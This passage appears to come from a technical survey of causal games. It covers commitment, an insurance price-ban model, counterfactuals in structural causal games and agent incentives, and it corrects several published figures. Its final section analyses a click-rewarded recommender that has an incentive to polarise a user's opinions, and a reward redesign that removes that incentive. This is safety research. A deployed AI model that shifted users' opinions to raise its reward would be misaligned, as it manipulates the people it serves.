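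Changing an original variable can remove arrows between decision rules. Suppose a public reform hides education from the firm. The firm no longer needs to know the worker's rule, because it can no longer use education to infer temperament. Half of all applicants are hard-working, so the firm hires everybody, and no worker has a reason to go to university. This is the only rational outcome. The worker gets 5, the best payoff in the game, and the firm still gets ½.

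A designer may want a guarantee that covers every equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues consider requiring that a job offer be at least as likely in every equilibrium after an intervention as in any equilibrium before it. An intervention that makes all workers hard-working, and that both agents know about, meets this requirement because the firm then hires every applicant it meets. Leaving the game unchanged fails the requirement because the probability of an offer is 0.85 in one equilibrium. The paper gives this probability as 9/10, which is the figure for hard workers only. Mishra and colleagues concede that a government can tax or reward people more easily than it can change their temperament.

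Partial knowledge can make a reward backfire. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that person goes free and the other gets five years. In the only equilibrium, both testify and serve a total of four years.

Now the designer tells Alice that both will go free if both stay silent, but withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. In the game Alice believes she is playing, mutual silence is a second equilibrium. If she is equally likely to stay silent or testify, while Bob testifies, the expected total is ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5 years, half a year more than if both testified. The offer can change Alice's choice only if she thinks Bob has heard it too. If she knew that he hadn't, she would expect him to testify and would do the same.

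### Commitment

An agent may gain by publicly committing to a decision rule before the game begins. Mishra and colleagues use an example in which a leader plays top or bottom and a follower plays left or right without seeing the leader's move. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

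Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to top is left. The only equilibrium therefore gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower plays right, and the leader gets 3 and the follower 2.

In the mechanised graph, a commitment is an intervention on the leader's decision-rule variable. It cuts the arrow from the follower's rule, so the leader no longer responds to what the follower does. This restriction makes the commitment useful. Without it, the leader would want to switch to top and get 4 once the follower played right, and a follower who expected this would play left.

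The leader can do better still by committing to randomise. If it plays top half the time, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so it plays right, and the leader gets 3.5. The best commitment is to play top with probability 2/3, which gives the leader

$$\tfrac23\times 4+\tfrac13\times 3=\tfrac{11}{3}$$

The follower is then indifferent, so this calculation assumes that it plays right. The leader can ensure that choice by playing top slightly less often, which barely reduces its payoff.

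A secret commitment is a post-policy intervention. The follower still plays left, as in the original equilibrium, and a leader who has committed to bottom gets 1, which is worse than making no commitment at all. (The paper's text gives 2, but its payoff table gives 1.)

### A ban on charging loyal customers more

Hammond and colleagues use a causal game to assess a regulatory proposal. UK home insurers attracted new customers with low prices, then raised the price at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer customers to switch, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

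The model has two firms and one customer, who already has a policy with one of them. Most of its numbers come from market data for 2013 to 2018. A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. The customer has a 72 per cent chance of being savvy, and a savvy customer can switch firms at a cost of £38. Otherwise the customer is inert and never switches. The first firm is assumed to have 60 per cent of the market. Each firm knows whether the customer is its own, but not whether the customer is savvy. The customer sees both prices before choosing.

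The firms know about the ban when they set their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. The ban limits each firm to pricing rules that ignore where the customer is insured, which removes an arrow into each firm's decision. The customer's gain is the value of the insurance policy minus its price and any switching cost. Hammond and colleagues assume that the agents play a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium without randomising, and report the following results.

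| | Before the ban | After the ban | Ban and no switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 (firm one), £250 (firm two) | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | the same | £224 |
| Average customer's gain | £52 | about £23 | £72 |

Before the ban, the customer gains 296 − 244 = £52 by renewing. After it, firm one's customers gain £8 and firm two's gain £46, so the average gain is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = £23.20 (the paper prints £23.12). The ban hurts customers in this model because a firm can no longer offer a low price to its rival's customers without also giving it to its own, so both firms have less reason to compete.

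The paper also reports that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points. Savvy customers gain £52 whether they renew or switch, so the authors count four outcomes before the ban, in which the savvy customers of neither firm, one firm, the other firm or both firms switch. The shares of customers who switch are 0, 43.2, 28.8 and 72 per cent, averaging 36. After the ban they count two outcomes, with shares of 0 and 43.2 per cent, averaging 21.6. This calculation assumes that all the equilibria are equally likely, but nothing in the model supports this assumption.

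The switching result has a more basic problem. If a firm's savvy customers left when it charged £244, it could keep them all by charging £243. The outcomes with switching are therefore not equilibria. Without them, switching is zero before the ban, so the ban can't reduce it.

The prices after the ban are not an equilibrium either. At £288 and £250, firm one's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, firm two can win them by cutting its price to £249, which would raise its expected profit from 0.4 × 44 = £17.60 to 0.832 × 43 = £35.78. If they leave, firm one can keep them by cutting its own price to £287. No pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium. The firms would keep undercutting each other until firm two did better by charging its own customers the full £296, and then the cycle would start again.

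An equilibrium after the ban must therefore involve random prices, but every customer still pays more than the £244 they paid before. A firm can always keep its own customers by charging no more than £37 above its rival's lowest price. It will never set a price that would earn less than this guaranteed profit, even if that price won over every savvy customer. Applying this argument to each firm in turn rules out all prices below about £250.

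Removing the switching cost as well does make the ban help customers, though by less than the paper reports. If both firms charged £224, at least one of them could gain by charging £223 and winning all the savvy customers. Suppose instead that the firms randomise and that inert customers still never switch. Firm one then makes an expected £15.12, the same as it would get by charging £296 and selling only to its inert customers. It never charges less than about £223, so firm two can win every savvy customer at that price and make £14.17. The policy is worth £90 more than it costs to supply, so after the firms' profits the average customer gains about £61. That is £9 more than before the ban, while Hammond and colleagues calculate an improvement of £20.

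They describe the model as highly simplified and intend it as an illustration. Its advantage over the regulator's informal causal diagrams is that anyone can check the result, find any errors and see which conclusions still hold once those errors are corrected.

### Guiding a team through one member

Designers can also use a pre-policy intervention to steer agents towards one of many equilibria. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Guiding every agent can be impractical. At a busy junction, for example, nobody can instruct all the self-driving cars at once, but instructing one car might be enough if the others adjust to it.

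The method gives one chosen agent a secondary goal, such as following a particular convention. It adds a new parent to that agent's decision, and a small neural network learns to compute the parent's signal from the agent's observations and a measure of progress towards the secondary goal. This signal feeds into the part of the agent that estimates how good the agent's situation or actions are. The chosen agent also earns an extra reward for the secondary goal, while the others earn only the team's reward. All the agents keep learning, so they can adapt to the change.

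The paper measures the effect of a signalling rule $\sigma_{pre}$ by how much it raises the probability of the desired total payoff $u^*$, which combines the team's task and the secondary goal:

$$P(U_{tot}=u^*\mid do(\sigma_{pre}))-P(U_{tot}=u^*)$$

Both terms are averages over equilibria, so the measure requires a probability for each equilibrium. Under technical conditions, there is provably a signalling rule that maximises this difference, and one for which it is not negative. Even the best rule may still have no noticeable effect.

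They also use relevance graphs to predict which training methods will work. Without guidance, the agents' decisions form a cycle, which makes it hard for the agents to learn separately. In their diagrams, guiding one agent removes the cycle, so agents that learn separately should do better.

They tested this in a navigation task, in which agents move at the same time, and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players take turns with incomplete information. In Hanabi, the secondary goal was "5 Save", a convention that human players use. Each result is an average over five training runs.

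In the navigation task, agents that learned separately with the method completed the task about as well as agents trained jointly by a standard algorithm. In Hanabi, separate learners with the method matched or beat jointly trained ones. With the extra reward but no signalling network, the agents still achieved the secondary goal but did worse at the main task. Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but often failed to achieve the secondary goal. The main text presents these results as learning curves and gives no numbers for the size of the gains.

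The paper treats the agents' consistent use of the convention in Hanabi as strong evidence that they reached the preferred equilibrium. But agents can follow a convention without being in equilibrium. Showing that they were in equilibrium would require checking whether any agent could do better by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. The method also requires the designer to know the game's structure in advance, and the experiments fixed which agent to guide, so they don't show how to choose one.

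## Counterfactual questions in games

Suppose a worker in the job-market game skipped university, and we want to know what they would have got if they had gone. A worker picked at random is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, but this worker's choice may be evidence of laziness. The question is counterfactual because we have to use evidence from the actual case to work out an imagined one. Hammond and colleagues answer such questions by extending structural causal models to games.

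### Structural causal games

A structural causal game is a causal game in which every variable has one extra parent, a noise variable. The noise variables are independent of one another and contain all the randomness. Once each agent has a deterministic decision rule, which may depend on the noise as well as the agent's observations, the game becomes a structural causal model.

In the job-market game, the noise variable for $T$ determines whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. The payoffs are deterministic functions of the other variables, so their noise variables have no effect. The noise variables for $D^1$ and $D^2$ matter when the worker or the firm randomises.

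Nobody can observe the noise or intervene on it. Interventions must also be deterministic, so we represent a random one, such as the lottery for university places, by adding a noise variable for the draw.

Agents still choose probabilities, as in an ordinary MAID. Hammond and colleagues considered letting each agent choose a deterministic function and a distribution for its noise. They rejected this because it would change what a decision rule is and allow interventions upstream of a random variable, which structural causal models rule out. The model therefore needs a fixed method for turning an agent's probabilities into a function of noise.

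### How an agent randomises

Many such methods give the same probabilities but different counterfactual answers. Suppose an agent sees a red or green light and then says yes or no. Its decision rule is to say yes half the time, whatever the colour. The light was red and the agent said yes. What would it have said if the light had been green?

| How the agent randomises | Chance of yes to green, given yes to red |
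|---|---|
| One coin, where heads means yes to either colour | 1 |
| One coin, where heads means yes to red and no to green | 0 |
| A separate coin for each colour | ½ |

The agent says yes half of the time to each colour under all of these methods, so no record of its behaviour could distinguish them. The methods also give the same probabilities under interventions. If somebody turns the light green before the agent has said anything, the chance of a yes is ½ under each method. A rationality relation doesn't distinguish them either, because it restricts the agent's probabilities but not how the agent produces them.

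Hammond and colleagues use separate coins. For every decision rule $\pi_D$ and every decision context $\mathrm{pa}_D$, the noise for $D$ includes an independent variable whose values are the available actions:

$$P\big(E_D^{\pi_D,\mathrm{pa}_D}=d\big)=\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

The variable for the agent's decision rule and context determines its action, so what the agent did in one context is no evidence about what it would have done in another. This matches the idea of a behavioural policy. Fox proves that each decision rule corresponds to exactly one function of this kind and that averaging over the noise gives back the original probabilities, so the game's equilibria stay the same.

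The noise is also independent between decision rules, so an agent's choice under one rule gives no information about what it would choose under another, even if the rules are almost identical. Suppose an agent said yes under a rule that gives yes a probability of 0.50. If we imagine the same situation with the same rule, it certainly says yes again. But if we imagine a rule that gives yes a probability of 0.51, the noise is drawn again and the agent says yes with probability 0.51.

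Another method avoids this jump. The agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and says yes if the number is below the probability in its rule. An agent that said yes at 0.50 would then also say yes at 0.51.

Hammond and colleagues present their method as one simple option among many, for cases where we know nothing about how the agent randomises. But if the firm's automated hiring system draws one random number for each applicant, for instance, we can see this in its code, and we should use the function in the code instead.

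The method makes no difference in the equilibria of the job-market game as long as the agents keep their rules. In each equilibrium, neither agent randomises in more than one context, so a random choice in one context can't be evidence about a random choice in another.

### Which decision rules carry over

We can also learn from evidence which equilibrium the agents are playing. This is no problem if we imagine a secret change, because the agents keep their decision rules. But if we imagine a change they would have known about, they might have chosen different rules, and we have to decide which of their actual rules to keep.

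Under what Hammond and colleagues call the simplicity principle, we recompute every decision rule, and evidence about the actual equilibrium has no bearing on the new one. Evidence about chance variables, such as the worker's temperament, still carries over to the counterfactual through the noise variables.

This can throw away information we should use. Suppose a shop opens on either Saturday or Sunday, and its owner doesn't care which. A customer knows the owner's rule and decides whether to travel on Saturday, on Sunday or not at all. Finding the shop open is worth 10 to her, and the fare is 2. We know that the rule is to open on Saturday. On which day would she have travelled if the fare had been 3?

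The natural answer is Saturday, since the fare is unrelated to the owner's choice. But under the simplicity principle, the owner chooses again and may choose Sunday, so Sunday is also an answer.

The closest-possible-world principle keeps as many of the actual rules as possible. In an appendix, Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for finding them:

1. Keep every decision rule that the change cannot reach. These are the rules that the intervention does not set directly and that are not downstream of a changed mechanism variable.
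2. Sort the decision rules into strongly connected components, as in Koller and Milch's algorithm for solving games, and go through the components in order.
3. For each component that we haven't kept, compare the set of rational responses in the actual case with the set after the change. If the two sets are the same, keep the actual rules. Otherwise, recompute them.

The fare belongs to the customer's payoffs, and no route leads from there to the owner's rule, so step 1 keeps the owner's rule of opening on Saturday. The customer's rule is downstream of the fare, so it goes through step 3. Travelling on Saturday is her only best response whether the fare is 2 or 3, so the algorithm keeps her rule too. If the fare had been 12, she would have stayed at home, so the algorithm would recompute her rule.

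The pseudocode doesn't quite do this as printed. It inserts the new parameters at the start, so both sides of the comparison use them. It would therefore compare the customer's best responses at a fare of 12 with themselves, find no difference and keep her rule of travelling on Saturday. That rule isn't rational at a fare of 12, so the query would have no answer. The comparison works only if the actual side uses the old parameters.

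The algorithm can also discard a rule that the agent would have had no reason to change. Suppose nobody attends university and the firm's rule is to hire everybody. If the firm learned that the worker would always attend, hiring everybody would still be a best response. But the set of best responses would change, because the firm previously had to hire non-graduates and could treat graduates as it liked, whereas now it would have to hire graduates and could treat non-graduates as it liked. The algorithm therefore recomputes the firm's rule, and we no longer know how the firm would treat a non-graduate. A principle that really kept as much as possible would keep the actual rule whenever it remained rational.

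In the rest of their paper, Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle, which is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on cyclic causal models.

### The procedure

The three steps for ordinary structural causal models also work for games, but we now have to go through them for each rational outcome. Suppose we observe $z$ and want the probability of $x$ under an intervention $I$:

1. Abduction: for each rational outcome $\pi$ that fits the evidence, update the probabilities of the noise.
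2. Action: apply the intervention, keep the decision rules that carry over and recompute the others. This gives one or more new outcomes $\pi'$.
3. Prediction: for each pair of outcomes, work out the probability of $x$ under $\pi'$, using the updated noise.

The answer is the set of all the results:

$$\Big\{\int P^{\pi'}(x_I\mid e)\,P^{\pi}(e\mid z)\,de\;:\;\pi\in\mathcal R(z),\;\pi'\in\mathcal R_I,\;\pi'_K=\pi_K\Big\}$$

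Here $e$ stands for the values of the noise variables, and $x_I$ for $x$ in the imagined case. The set $\mathcal R(z)$ contains the rational outcomes of the original game that allow $z$, and $\mathcal R_I$ contains those of the changed game. $K$ is the set of decision rules that carry over. If the intervention is random, we also average over its new noise variable, whose distribution doesn't depend on the evidence.

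For a secret intervention, all the rules carry over, so $\pi'$ always equals $\pi$. Under the simplicity principle, $K$ is empty for any public intervention, and we pair every outcome in $\mathcal R(z)$ with every outcome in $\mathcal R_I$.

### A worker who skipped university

We now ask what the worker who skipped university would have got by going. We treat this as a secret change, so the firm keeps its hiring rule. The answer differs across the three families of equilibria.

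- If nobody attends, skipping university is no evidence about temperament. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and the firm hires graduates with some probability $q$ between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is $5q-(½\times1+½\times2)=5q-3/2$, which can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2.
- If half of the hard workers and no lazy ones attend, a non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3. The firm hires every graduate, so the expected payoff is $5-(\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times2)=10/3$.
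- If everybody attends, we could not have observed a worker who skipped university, so these equilibria contribute no answer.

The complete answer is therefore every value from −3/2 to 7/2, and the second kind of equilibrium gives 10/3. The published article by Hammond and colleagues gives 7/2 as the only answer, and Fox's thesis repeats this.

The paper's other results show that this must be a mistake. When nobody attends university, skipping it is no evidence about the worker, so the answer has to match the one for a random worker whom the government secretly forces to attend. For that worker, the paper gives −3/2 as well as 7/2.

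We can check the second equilibrium in a similar way. There, a quarter of all workers attend by choice and get 4. A random worker forced to attend gets 7/2 on average. If $y$ is the average for the three quarters who would otherwise have stayed away, then

$$\tfrac14\times4+\tfrac34\,y=\tfrac72,\quad\text{so}\quad y=\tfrac{10}{3}$$

The figure of 7/2 would be right if the firm were certain to hire graduates and if skipping university were no evidence of laziness. Both conditions hold only when nobody attends and $q=1$.

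The next table compares the worker's expected payoff from university in a prediction, an intervention and a counterfactual.

| | Nobody attends | Half of hard workers attend | Everybody attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| We observe that the worker attended | impossible | 4 | 7/2 |
| The government secretly forces a random worker to attend | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| The worker skipped university, but we imagine that they attended | −3/2 to 7/2 | 10/3 | impossible |

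Suppose we also learn that, in the second equilibrium, the firm rejected the worker after they skipped university. The firm didn't see the worker's temperament, so the rejection is no further evidence about it. The worker's counterfactual payoff with a degree is therefore still 10/3, more than the 0 they actually got.

This doesn't mean that skipping university was a mistake. Before the firm decided, neither a hard worker nor a lazy one could expect to do better by attending.

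### A worker who never attends

Hammond and colleagues also ask about decision rules. Given that the worker's rule is never to attend university, what payoff would the worker have got if the rule had been always to attend? The firm can adapt to this change because it is public.

The evidence implies that we are in an equilibrium where nobody attends. Because hard-working and lazy workers follow the same rule, it provides no information about the worker's temperament. If everybody attended instead, the firm would hire every graduate, and the worker would get 5 − 3/2 = 7/2.

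Here both principles give the printed answer, which is correct. The simplicity principle recomputes the firm's rule automatically, and the closest-possible-world principle recomputes it because the firm's set of best responses changes.

After this change, the payoffs are the same as in the original equilibria in which everybody attends, but more outcomes are possible. Because we have fixed the worker's rule from outside, the worker no longer needs a reason to attend, so the firm can hire non-graduates with any probability. In the original equilibria, that probability can be at most 3/5. Hammond and colleagues say instead that the outcomes are the same in both cases.

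We can also combine evidence about an action with a change to a rule. Suppose a worker skipped university, and we ask what they would have got if the firm had known that everybody would attend. The answer is 7/2 if nobody attended before the change and 10/3 if half of the hard workers did. The firm hires every graduate in both cases, but the second answer is lower because skipping university is then evidence of laziness. When the change was secret, the first case gave a range of answers, because we didn't know how the firm would treat a graduate it never expected to meet. When the change is public, the firm expects graduates and has to work out how to treat them.

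### What a counterfactual needs that an intervention does not

To predict the effect of an intervention, we need the game's probability tables, the direction of its causal arrows and an assumption about how agents choose. A counterfactual may also require the functions that produce the tables from noise, including those that agents use to randomise. If the agents would have known about the change, we also need a principle for deciding which of their decision rules stay the same.

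Some counterfactuals need only an ordinary causal game. For the worker who skipped university, the evidence concerned only temperament, which going to university doesn't change. We could therefore take the payoffs that hard and lazy workers would get if forced to attend, and weight them by 1/3 and 2/3. The noise functions matter when the evidence includes the result of a random process that might have turned out differently in the imagined case, as with the agent that answered yes to a red light.

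Hammond and colleagues recommend ordinary causal games for anyone who doesn't need counterfactuals, because these games require less knowledge. Structural causal games can also separate a variable's effects along different causal paths. In the second equilibrium, for example, university affects a hard worker's payoff through the cost of study and the chance of a job, and the two effects cancel.

### Counterfactuals in game trees

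We can also use a game tree to answer some counterfactual questions, with a method from work on probability trees. As Hammond and colleagues describe it, we first adjust the branch probabilities to fit the evidence, then apply the intervention, and finally restore the original probabilities on all branches after it. The method therefore keeps the chance outcomes from before the intervention and redraws the later ones.

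This makes the answer depend on the order of events in the tree. Suppose you bet on tails without seeing the coin, and the coin landed heads. Would you have won if you had bet on heads?

If the toss comes before the bet in the tree, the coin has already landed heads when we change the bet, so you would certainly have won. If the bet comes first, changing it restores the coin's original probabilities, and you would have won with probability ½. Yet both trees give the same probabilities for every strategy, so an analyst who only wanted the equilibria could use either.

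The order of the tree thus contains a hidden assumption about what would have stayed the same, which a structural causal game makes explicit. If no arrow runs from the bet to the coin, the coin depends only on its own noise, so it would still have landed heads with a different bet.

We can repair the tree by putting all the noise in chance nodes at the top and letting agents choose only deterministic strategies, which may depend on that noise. This also helps with public changes. Without the repair, the method can give wrong answers if the evidence comes from a part of the tree after a point where the old and new strategies differ.

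Trees still have other limits. An intervention on a node can depend only on what happened earlier along the path. If a game ends early on some paths, certain variables have no value there, so some questions about them have no clear meaning.

### Agents who follow a causal model

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects causal models and games without using payoffs. It takes a structural causal model, fixes the values of its noise and labels some of its variables as agents' decisions. It then builds a causal concurrent game structure, a diagram in which each node is a state of the world and each arrow represents the moves agents make simultaneously. A move is an intervention that sets the agent's variable. Agents whose variables come later in the causal order move later, so the diagram is a tree.

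In one example, a human driver and an automatic driving assistant share control of a car with an obstacle ahead. The car hits the obstacle only if both keep driving. According to the model's equations, a distracted driver keeps driving, a detector signals the obstacle, and the assistant then brakes. The driver is distracted, but there is no collision.

The driver and the detector move first, which gives four possible states, and the assistant moves second, which gives eight. To find out what would have happened if the detector had failed to signal, we follow the branch where the driver keeps driving and the detector gives no signal. In that branch, the assistant's equation makes it keep driving, so the car hits the obstacle.

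Kerkhove and colleagues use the term "causal strategy profile" for the plan in which each agent does what its equation prescribes, given the moves so far. They prove that if some agents depart from this plan while the others follow it, the final state is the one that the causal model predicts under the corresponding intervention. They use this to show that a group's choice caused an outcome, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define "cause", exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, provided everybody else followed their equations.

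Because the noise is fixed and each agent's equation gives one action, each question of this kind has a single answer. For the same reason, this approach does not require deciding how agents randomise or which equilibrium carries over, as structural causal games do.

But the approach can't show how agents would adapt to an announcement. Suppose that, under its equation, the firm hires only graduates. If the government announced that a lottery would decide who went to university, the firm would still reject non-graduates, even though they would now be as likely as graduates to be hard-working. Kerkhove and colleagues note that one could add payoffs to their structure and analyse it as a game, but leave this for other work.

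## What an agent has an incentive to observe, respond to or influence

So far we have used counterfactuals to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They can also show whether an agent gains by influencing one particular part of its environment. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this idea and three related ones for an agent that makes a single decision:

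- A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by knowing it before deciding.
- There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy makes the decision respond to it.
- A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it.
- There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent's decision affects its payoff by way of that variable.

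People have traditionally used influence diagrams to make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it good at earning its reward. A single decision in their models can represent a prediction or the choice of a whole policy for a longer task. These models are the one-agent case of structural causal games.

### Value of information

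Let $\mathcal U$ be the sum of the agent's utility variables, and $\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M)=\max_\pi\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]$ the most it can expect to get in the model $\mathcal M$. A variable $X$ has value of information for a decision $D$ if the agent can get more with an observation arrow from $X$ to $D$ than without one:

$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\not\to D})<\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\to D})$$

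The traveller who chooses between the beach and the museum gets 7 with the weather forecast and 6 without it, so the forecast is worth 1 to her. The weather itself also has value of information, because she would get ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 if she could see it before choosing. Value of information isn't defined for descendants of the decision, since adding an arrow from a descendant to the decision would create a cycle.

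The graphical criterion is the test for ignorable information from earlier, applied to one observation. We add the arrow from $X$ to $D$ and check whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate $X$ from the payoffs that the decision can affect. The graph allows value of information if they do not:

$$X\not\perp \mathbf U\cap\mathrm{Desc}_D\mid (\mathrm{Pa}_D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\}$$

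This criterion is sound and complete, as are the criteria for the other three concepts. Soundness means that if the criterion shows no incentive, no choice of probabilities and utilities on that graph can create one. Completeness means that if it shows an incentive, at least one choice does create it, though a particular system with the same graph may still lack the incentive. For example, if the museum had a utility of 9 instead of 6, the traveller would go there even after a good forecast, because the beach would give her only 8. The forecast would then have no value to her, although the graph is the same. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a forerunner of the 2021 paper, therefore describes the incentives inferred from a graph as potential incentives.

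The example of the traveller with the better museum also shows why completeness was hard to prove. The forecast still helps her predict how much she would enjoy the beach, but it no longer helps her choose. An open path guarantees only that some numbers make the payoff depend on the observation. To prove completeness, one has to find numbers for which the observation improves the decision. Other researchers had already proved soundness, and Everitt and colleagues gave what they believe is the first correct proof of completeness.

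### A grade predictor and a protected attribute

In their first example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and it is rewarded for accuracy. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. Gender has no effect on grades.

Suppose half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B attended a well-funded school. Students from well-funded schools have a 90 per cent chance of getting high grades, and other students have a 30 per cent chance. The predictor receives a payoff of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected payoff is its accuracy.

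| What the predictor sees | Best predictions | Accuracy | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, with or without race | high for well-funded schools, low for others | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Race only | high for group A, low for group B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Neither | high for everybody | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

School has value of information for the predictor, but gender has none. Race has none either if the predictor sees the school, because race affects grades only through the school. The predictor may still have reason to treat applicants of different races differently, because race affects school and school helps predict grades.

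Response incentives show why that is wrong. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if changing $X$ from outside would change the decision in at least one case:

$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for some value } x \text{ and some noise } \varepsilon$$

Here $D_x$ is the decision after $do(X=x)$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if all optimal policies respond to it.

Suppose an applicant from group B went to a poorly funded school, so the predictor gives her a low predicted grade. Whether her prediction would have been different if she had belonged to group A depends on the noise that determines which school she attends, but we can bound how often it would. At most 20 per cent of applicants would attend a poorly funded school if they belonged to group A, whereas 80 per cent of group B attend one. So at most a quarter of the group B applicants at poorly funded schools would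 have attended one either way. For at least three quarters of them, a different race would have meant a different school and a different prediction.

To apply the graphical criterion, we first delete the arrows to the decision from all observations that fail the value of information test. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting graph the minimal reduction. The graph allows a response incentive on $X$ if it still has a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In the example, we delete the arrow from gender, but the path from race through school to the prediction remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race.

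Everitt and colleagues link this result to counterfactual fairness, a standard due to Kusner and colleagues. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute from $a$ to $a'$ would leave the probability of every decision about them the same, given what the system observed:

$$P^{\pi}(D_{a'}=d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D,a)=P^{\pi}(D=d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D,a)$$

"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as gender, exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. This condition is stronger than the existence of a path from the attribute to the decision, which only makes unfairness possible. With a path but no response incentive, a predictor that sees gender could mark down women, but it would gain no accuracy by doing so.

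Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to hide the school from the predictor. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, so the incentive disappears. But race now has value of information, because accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 if the predictor gained access to race or to something that reveals it. The unfairness would then return. They warn that this can happen by accident, through unexpected correlations between race and the predictor's other inputs.

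With the numbers above, the remedy also makes the predictor less accurate, which the graph doesn't show. The fair version predicts high grades for everybody, so it is wrong about 58 per cent of group B, up from 26 per cent, and about 22 per cent of group A, up from 14. All of these errors are now in the applicants' favour, but a university that uses the predictions to offer extra teaching would miss everybody who needs it. A designer can use the criterion to satisfy one definition of fairness, but not to decide whether that definition is right for the purpose.

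### A recommender and its users' opinions

In the second example, a system chooses a series of posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and whether the user clicks depends on both the posts and the changed opinions. The designers want the system to tailor the posts to the user's interests, but not to polarise her to make her more predictable.

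A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable depends on its parents:

$$\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M)<\max_{g^X}\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{g^X})$$

Here $g^X$ is a new function for $X$ that may use only the parents and noise $X$ already has, and $\mathcal M_{g^X}$ is the model with $g^X$ replacing the old function. The graph allows value of control if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility variable. In the recommender's diagram, every variable other than the decision meets this condition, including the user's original opinions. The recommender might well benefit if those opinions were different, but it cannot change them.

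The 2019 paper's "intervention incentives" had the same weakness. Carey (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objects that they include events the agent cannot bring about and therefore overstate the incentives that shape its policy. An instrumental control incentive excludes such cases by asking what the agent can achieve through its own decision. It exists in a decision context $\mathrm{pa}_D$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision $d$ such that

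$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

The nested counterfactual $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ is the payoff if $X$ had the value it would have taken under decision $d$, while everything else followed the agent's actual decision.

Suppose calm posts leave the user's opinions moderate and polarising posts make her partisan. Her chances of clicking, again with invented numbers, are as follows.

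| | Moderate opinions | Partisan opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Polarising posts | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The recommender gets 0.4 from calm posts and 0.6 from polarising ones, so it polarises the user. If she saw polarising posts but kept the opinions she would have had after calm ones, the recommender would get only 0.3. Because this differs from 0.6, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. If her opinions didn't change, she would find polarising posts less attractive than calm ones, by 0.1. The recommender does better with polarising posts only because they also change her opinions, which adds 0.3.

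The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility variable. All four criteria give the following results for the two examples.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's gender | no | no | no | no |
| Applicant's race | no | possible | possible | no |
| Applicant's school | possible | possible | possible | no |
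| User's original opinions | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Recommender's model of them | possible | possible | possible | no |
| User's changed opinions | not defined | no | possible | possible |

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to influence the user's opinions by changing the reward. A separately trained model predicts how likely the user would be to click on each post if she still had her original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for these predicted clicks instead of real ones. The posts can still change her opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward. In the example, calm posts now give a reward of 0.4 and polarising ones 0.3, so the recommender chooses calm posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it has a reason to find posts she likes.

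The fix depends on how the designers train the prediction model. If the training data come from users who have already seen many of the recommender's posts, the predictions will include the effect of changed opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

An instrumental control incentive doesn't imply that the agent will change the variable. If polarising posts earned only 0.35 from a partisan user, the recommender would choose calm posts. It would still have the incentive, because calm posts earn 0.4 from a moderate user and 0.2 from a partisan, so it does better by keeping her moderate. The absence of an incentive also doesn't imply that the agent will leave the variable unchanged. Suppose a moderate user clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.5. The redesigned recommender would then choose them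 because she likes them, and she would become partisan as a side effect. Definitions of intention try to distinguish these cases more finely.

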